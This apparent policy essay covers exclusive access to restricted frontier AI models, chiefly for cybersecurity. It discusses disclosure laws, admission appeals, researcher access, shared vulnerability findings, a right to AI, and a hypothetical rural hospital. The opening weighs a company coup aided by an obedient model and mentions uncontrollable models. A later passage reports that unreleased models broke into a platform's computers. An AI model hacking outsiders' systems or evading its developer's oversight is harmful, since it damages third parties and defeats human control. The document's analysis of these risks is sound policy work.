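The argument depends on AI being able to replace the people who could stop a coup, which it cannot do yet. Patel, who also fears a concentration of power inside the leading company, notes that AI has still not automated white-collar jobs from start to finish. The argument also depends on the company having a large lead. A nine-week lead would be enough to find many software flaws but not to replace an army, though the lead could grow if self-improvement accelerates.

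The plotters would also have to hide what they were doing from their colleagues. More than two dozen people discussed Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal models with a reporter, so these companies are currently bad at keeping secrets. Secrecy would be easier if fewer employees knew what the best model was doing. The plotters would also need the model to obey them. They couldn't rely on a model that its developer can't control, though such a model would be dangerous in other ways.

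Other researchers doubt that capability turns into power so quickly. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI changes society slowly, because people and institutions take a long time to adopt it and can keep control as they do. On that view, a company could have a model that is brilliant at strategy and still lack the ships, courts and public support that governing requires. Hacking is a partial exception, because an attacker can damage systems that others have already built. The paper also warns that limiting AI to a few organisations would itself concentrate power, so it reaches a similar view of exclusive access despite very different expectations about AI.

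Releasing every model would not remove the danger either, because a model that is good at hacking could help a small group of officers disable a country's communications at a critical moment, whether or not they worked for its developer. Defenders need time with such a model before everyone gets it, which is why some programmes give approved outsiders access first. These programmes also slightly weaken the developer's monopoly. If only the developer uses the model, defenders benefit only if the developer shares what it finds.

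The evidence so far doesn't show that a coup of this kind is close, but it does support taking easy precautions now, such as keeping permanent records of who used an internal model and for what. Such precautions would be much harder to introduce once someone had a reason to resist them.

### What companies must disclose about internal use

Much regulation takes effect when a company offers a product to others. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), from the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models inside companies. Events in 2026 support this argument. Unreleased OpenAI models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, harming people outside OpenAI who could not use or study those models.

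The most specific US rules are in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to do the following:

| What the company must do | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model evading oversight | The public |
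| Send summaries of any assessments of those risks, normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another authority for the most urgent cases |
| Publish a report about a new frontier model before or when making it available to others | The public |

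The public therefore learns a company's general approach to internal models, but not necessarily which models it has. A company has to publish a detailed report on a model only when it releases the model, so a model that stays internal may never get one. California officials learn more, but the law exempts what they receive from public records requests. Companies can also remove trade secrets and security information from what they publish, but they must describe and justify what they remove. Discovering a weakness in encryption does not by itself seem to count as a critical safety incident, so the law probably did not require the companies to report the findings they announced in December.

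The European Union's AI Act also focuses on models that companies put on the market. Its introductory text generally excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act would cover a model that runs part of a public service, but might not cover one that only proves theorems. The US review framework that began in August is voluntary and secret.

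Amodei wants federal law to go further by making testing compulsory and giving evaluators roughly the same access as employees. In passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei would also require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, public disclosure of serious incidents, and a government power to block internal use. Lifland supports this power but expects officials to face hard, disputed decisions because nobody can yet measure the risks well. Amodei adds that federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed, a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

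Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a voluntary disclosure can leave out. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two but added that the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public could read that conclusion, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, as it did in METR's companion assessment.

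## How could outsiders benefit from models that stay restricted?

Some models will probably stay restricted because they are too useful to attackers or too hard to control. Rules that require developers to offer access on equal terms mainly help their competitors, while national subscriptions and offers of cheap energy depend on a government that can pay or bargain. Four other measures could reach more people: publishing admission criteria, with reasons for decisions and a way to appeal; reserving places and funding; giving independent researchers access; and sharing what a model finds. Funded help and shared repairs do the most to protect small organisations. Under the way companies and governments now run these four measures, outsiders have little say in who gets a restricted model or what its users examine first.

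### Reasons and appeals

In a fair admission process, the developer states publicly what evidence it wants, tells refused applicants which requirement they failed, and has someone other than the first reviewer hear appeals. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September 2026, do fairly well at stating what evidence they want. If an applicant qualifies only for a lower tier, Anthropic also grants that tier straight away while it reviews the rest of the application.

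Appeals are the weak point of these access programs. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply, but its published rules don't mention independent review. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes failing twice, hearing that support could do nothing, and switching to another product. A few complaints don't show how common wrong refusals are, but OpenAI has admitted to a fault in its verification process. After correcting it, the company removed access from the affected individuals and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

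The main objection to giving rejected applicants detailed reasons is that impostors would learn what to fake. US lenders face the same problem, but the law still requires them to tell applicants the main reasons for refusing credit. A developer could tell a firm that it couldn't confirm the firm's registration, without revealing how it detects forged documents. An independent reviewer could see both the reason and the detection methods. Appeals would also take up skilled reviewers' time, which is already short. Anthropic warns that high demand is pushing reviews for its middle tier past the two-week target.

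Even a perfect appeals process would help only applicants who met the criteria but were wrongly refused. An organisation that didn't meet them would get only an accurate explanation of why it was refused.

### Reserved places and funded help

A developer that selects participants by their importance, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, will tend to choose large organisations. Reserving places or money for small ones corrects this. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, Glasswing's 200 or so members and OpenAI's 2,000 approved customers make up about 1% of it, although Anthropic has admitted more applicants since October.

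Poorer countries have had very few places in Project Glasswing. ComplexDiscovery listed 14 countries with organisations reported to be in its June expansion. India was the only one that the World Bank does not class as high-income, and none was in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic said it intended to expand much further. Public bodies in rich regions were not guaranteed quick entry either. The terms for the EU's cybersecurity agency were reportedly still under negotiation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. In a poorer country, a reserved place would probably do most good with the national computer emergency response team, because it could examine software for many ministries and hospitals.

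Subsidies have also gone first to specialists. IT Digest reported that the early recipients of OpenAI's $10 million in credits included Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, which all work in security. They can protect many other organisations, but those organisations don't choose what the specialists work on.

One current programme does start with small organisations. On 26 October, the White House's cyber office and the US health department launched Project Lifeline 250 (Geller, 2026, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*). For six months, companies including Microsoft and Cisco will give South Carolina's rural hospitals free services. They will help defend the hospitals' networks, supply backup devices that keep critical care going after an attack, and find and replace risky old equipment (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director rolls out latest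 pilot in South Carolina*). The state has 24 rural hospitals, according to a funding application from its health department (SCDHHS, 2025, *Project Narrative*). The pilot is too new to have results, but its organisers will use it to judge which tools would suit the whole country (Muoio, 2026, *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program*).

An older Microsoft programme had reached about 700 hospitals by late 2025, according to the National Rural Health Association's *700 rural hospitals and counting* (2025). Independent rural hospitals get 60% to 75% off many Microsoft products, and other benefits include free security assessments and staff training (AHA, 2025).

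Neither programme focuses on giving hospitals a restricted model, which is probably sensible. The main objection to reserved places is that fewer people could use them than there are places. A large security scan with Mythos 5.2 costs about $120, so $1 million in credits would buy about 8,300 scans. If a specialist needed four hours to check the results of each, checking them all would take more than 33,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work for one person.

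Help of this kind can also end suddenly. Starks reports that officials have not said what happens after the six months and have so far publicly discussed partnerships only with Republican-led states. Microsoft's free security updates for Windows 10, which it no longer normally supports, covered up to 250 devices per hospital. They were due to end on 14 October, 12 days before Lifeline began.

### Access for independent researchers

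Researchers can tell the public whether a restricted model is as capable or safe as its developer claims. To do this, they need the developer's permission to use the model or enough computing power to study a similar one.

Independent researchers can use Mythos through Defense Access, the lowest tier of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, but that tier doesn't cover developing attacks. Individuals therefore can't fully test the ability that led Anthropic to restrict the model. The programme loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't help someone studying what biological information the model can provide. Anthropic also stores most participants' data to watch for misuse, and researchers looking for weaknesses in its safeguards may therefore reveal their methods to the company as they work.

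The research grants that developers offer are usually small. OpenAI's long-running programme for researchers has offered up to $1,000 in credits. At Mythos prices, that would pay for eight of the scans described above.

Public schemes are larger but supply different resources. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give researchers computing time, data and some commercial models. By August 2025, it had supported more than 400 research teams. At the launch, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits, mainly for safety research, and Anthropic offered access to Claude to ten researchers working on climate change. Anyone could buy access to these models. However, a team could use NAIRR computing time to look inside an open-weight model that had caught up with the restricted models of four to seven months earlier, whereas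 even approved users of Mythos can't look inside it. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on the full resource, far more than the pilot received.

The main objection to developers' own access programmes is that the developer chooses the researchers and can remove them. In 2024 more than 300 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to suspend researchers for good-faith safety work. A stronger remedy would let a public body choose the researchers and allow the developer to refuse one only on specific security grounds.

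Developers can reply that every extra account is another target for thieves. If 500 researchers each had a 0.1% chance of having their account stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). For the most dangerous models, researchers could work under supervision on the developer's computers. That would be safer but slower, and it would be easier for researchers at a university near San Francisco than for those at one in Nairobi.

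### Sharing the findings and keeping the model

A developer can also restrict access to a model but share what it finds. When Anthropic confirms a flaw in open-source software, it tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to release a fix before publishing the details. By 2 November it had sent reports to 680 projects, according to its disclosure dashboard. Glasswing members are now allowed to share their own findings too, including with regulators, as Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports. Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats* treated this change as significant for hospitals because very few of them were members.

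Sharing a restricted model's findings reaches far more people than granting access to the model does, and they don't have to apply. The main objection is that reports arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck calculated that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and early November but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck also traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them.

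Some of this criticism goes too far. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared VulnCheck's numbers with Anthropic's and found that VulnCheck had counted only the 217 flaws marked as fixed in one list. Anthropic knew of 629 repairs, including those by maintainers who had never replied to its reports. The low number of attacks is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the flaws were minor or that maintainers repaired the serious ones in time.

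VulnCheck's complaint about wasted work is better founded. Of 34 reports that the curl project had published, its maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed nine. If each rejected report took two hours to check, the maintainers spent 38 hours on them. Since 26 October, the project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where attackers can read them too.

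Checking findings before sending them seems to help a great deal. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted project that has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, each with evidence that the maintainers can reproduce. Maintainers have repaired 80% of those flaws, compared with 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. Cornelißen is describing his own work, and 120 reports are much easier to handle than Anthropic's 5,000. But the result suggests that a developer could protect more people by sending fewer and better reports.

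Outsiders also need flaws repaired quickly. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so private warnings protect users for less time than they used to. A finished repair therefore helps outsiders more than a report does. The software company Red Hat had repaired 400 open-source flaws through its Lightwell project by October, according to Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. It opened the project's clearinghouse to all its customers, but not to other organisations.

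### Is there a right to use AI?

All four measures depend on the goodwill of a company or government. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, want to give people a legal claim instead. Their argument runs in four steps:

1. People increasingly need AI for education, work, health care and dealing with the state, so those without it lose equal opportunity.
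2. Developers train models on knowledge that the public produced, so the public has a claim on the results. Public libraries and the expiry of patents rest on a similar idea.
3. AI uses scarce energy and network capacity. Companies will respond by rationing access through prices, quotas and regional limits.
4. Unlimited use would harm future generations, and rationing by price would harm poor people now. A legal right should therefore guarantee fair access within limits on energy use.

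Crowcroft and colleagues suggest sharing limited capacity through rules such as max-min fairness, which gives the smallest users what they need before anyone gets more than an equal share. Suppose a system can handle 12 requests, and three people want to make 2, 5 and 10. An equal share is 4, but the first person needs only 2, so the other two split the remaining 10 and get 5 each. Splitting the capacity in proportion to demand would give the heaviest user about 7.

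Their forecast of scarcity rests on a very high estimate of demand. They assume that 1.47 billion phone users will each make 60 AI requests a second at peak times, or 88 billion requests a second if all the peaks coincide. If each user made one request a minute instead, the total would be 3,600 times smaller. Developers do ration computing power through usage limits, but this estimate can't establish how severe the rationing will become.

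It is harder to say what a right to AI would oblige anyone to provide. When Finland made broadband a legal right in 2010, it set a minimum speed of one megabit per second and required designated companies to supply it at a reasonable price. A right to AI would also have to specify how good a model people get, how much they can use it, at what price and from whom. Crowcroft and colleagues define the right as equitable access for all citizens within energy limits, which leaves these details open. A duty on governments not to cut people off without a reason and a hearing would cost little, and would have given users something to invoke against the June ban on Fable 5. A duty to supply a service would cost more, and Malawi's government, which would owe it to Malawians, could afford much less than Finland's.

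The argument supports access to ordinary models better than access to restricted ones. Patents last about 20 years, so the comparison with patents implies that the public should get an invention eventually, and open-weight models usually arrive within months. The claim based on training data could justify taxing developers as easily as giving everyone access. No plausible right would entitle a person to a tool that might shut down hospitals. But Crowcroft and colleagues write mainly about access to AI's *outputs*, and a developer could share many of those, such as software repairs, without releasing the model.

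### Public models

A government that had to supply AI could pay a company for it or provide its own, an approach Switzerland has tried. In September 2025 the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open-weight model, along with its code and training methods. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Roughly 40% of the text was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh.

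Apertus is less capable than frontier models. The larger of its two original versions has 70 billion weights, about a sixteenth as many as Amazon's Ergo, and its developers compared its performance with that of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Apertus is more convincing as a minimum service. The smaller version has 8 billion weights, which take up 4 GB at four bits each, so it fits on an ordinary laptop. A local council could use it to draft a letter in Romansh without sending anyone's details abroad. People who don't want to run it themselves can use it through hosts such as the nonprofit Public AI.

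India subsidises the computing instead. By late 2025 its government offered start-ups, researchers and public bodies more than 38,000 chips at about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. Users can run whichever open model suits them and change to a better one without waiting for the state to train it. This takes more skill than using a free chat app.

Whether an older model is good enough depends on the task. A model from 2025 can still explain a tax form, but it can't defend a network against attackers who have a model from 2026. A group of governments could in principle pay for a public frontier model. If it were as good at hacking as Mythos, they would have to restrict it too, but voters and courts could hold the people who choose its users to account, which they can't easily do with a company.

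### A hospital that cannot join

A hypothetical 25-bed hospital in a US state with no pilot programme has one technician and 120 computers, 30 of which still run Windows 10. It bought its patient records system from a large supplier but built its own appointment system. Anthropic left it out of Glasswing because an attack on it would affect thousands of people rather than 100 million. It can't get Defense Access either, since nobody there regularly does security work and its accounts don't meet the security rules, which become stricter on 15 December.

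| Measure | Effect on the hospital's security | What say the hospital gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons and appeals | It learns which account controls it lacks | It can contest its own refusal |
| A reserved place | Little, because the technician has no time to use the model | None |
| Funded help like Lifeline 250 | Specialists replace the old computers and set up backups, until the funding ends | Little, because the organisers choose the services |
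| Researcher access | Perhaps a warning about a device it owns | None |
| Shared findings | The supplier repairs the records system; nobody examines the appointment system | None |
| A security company with a restricted model | The company examines the appointment system and recommends repairs | It decides what the company examines |
| A legal right to AI | Depends on whether the right covers security help | It can go to court if the state provides nothing |
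| A public model like Apertus | Very little | Only what voters have |

A hospital that is refused access could still benefit by hiring a security company that has it. Anthropic lets approved firms use Mythos on a customer's behalf, provided that the firm's staff review the work and the customer gets only the finished report. It aims to decide on each such service in about a week. OpenAI doesn't let ordinary Daybreak users offer this kind of service, and directs firms that want to offer it to a separate partner programme.

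The repairs would cost far more than the search. If the $120 scan found 20 real flaws and each took six hours to fix, the repairs would take 120 hours. A technician with ten spare hours a week would need 12 weeks, and a contractor at $150 an hour would charge $18,000. Microsoft's *Rural Hospital Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) reports that rural hospitals have small budgets and struggle to recruit IT specialists. MedCity News' *Rural US Healthcare Has A Cybersecurity Problem* argues that these hospitals need trained staff, tested backups and plans for working without computers, and suggests paying for them from a $50 billion federal fund for rural health. For this hospital, the best use of the first few thousand dollars is probably to replace the 30 old computers, which doesn't require AI.

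Funded help, repairs from suppliers and a security company could therefore together make the hospital much safer without giving it any influence over the restricted model. If Anthropic decided to examine banking software before medical software, the hospital could only wait. Hospital executives noticed this early. In *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, Sha Edathumparampil, the technology chief of Baptist Health South Florida, argued that health systems should be working with AI developers alongside the big cloud and security companies.

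The independent body that Anthropic has suggested for choosing defenders could give hospitals a real say by including seats for them. Their representatives could help write the admission criteria and nominate the medical products that most need examining, and the developer would have to examine those products or publish its reasons for refusing. Large hospital groups would probably fill these seats unless the rules reserved some for small hospitals. Baptist Health, which has its own technology department, may have different priorities from a hospital with one technician.
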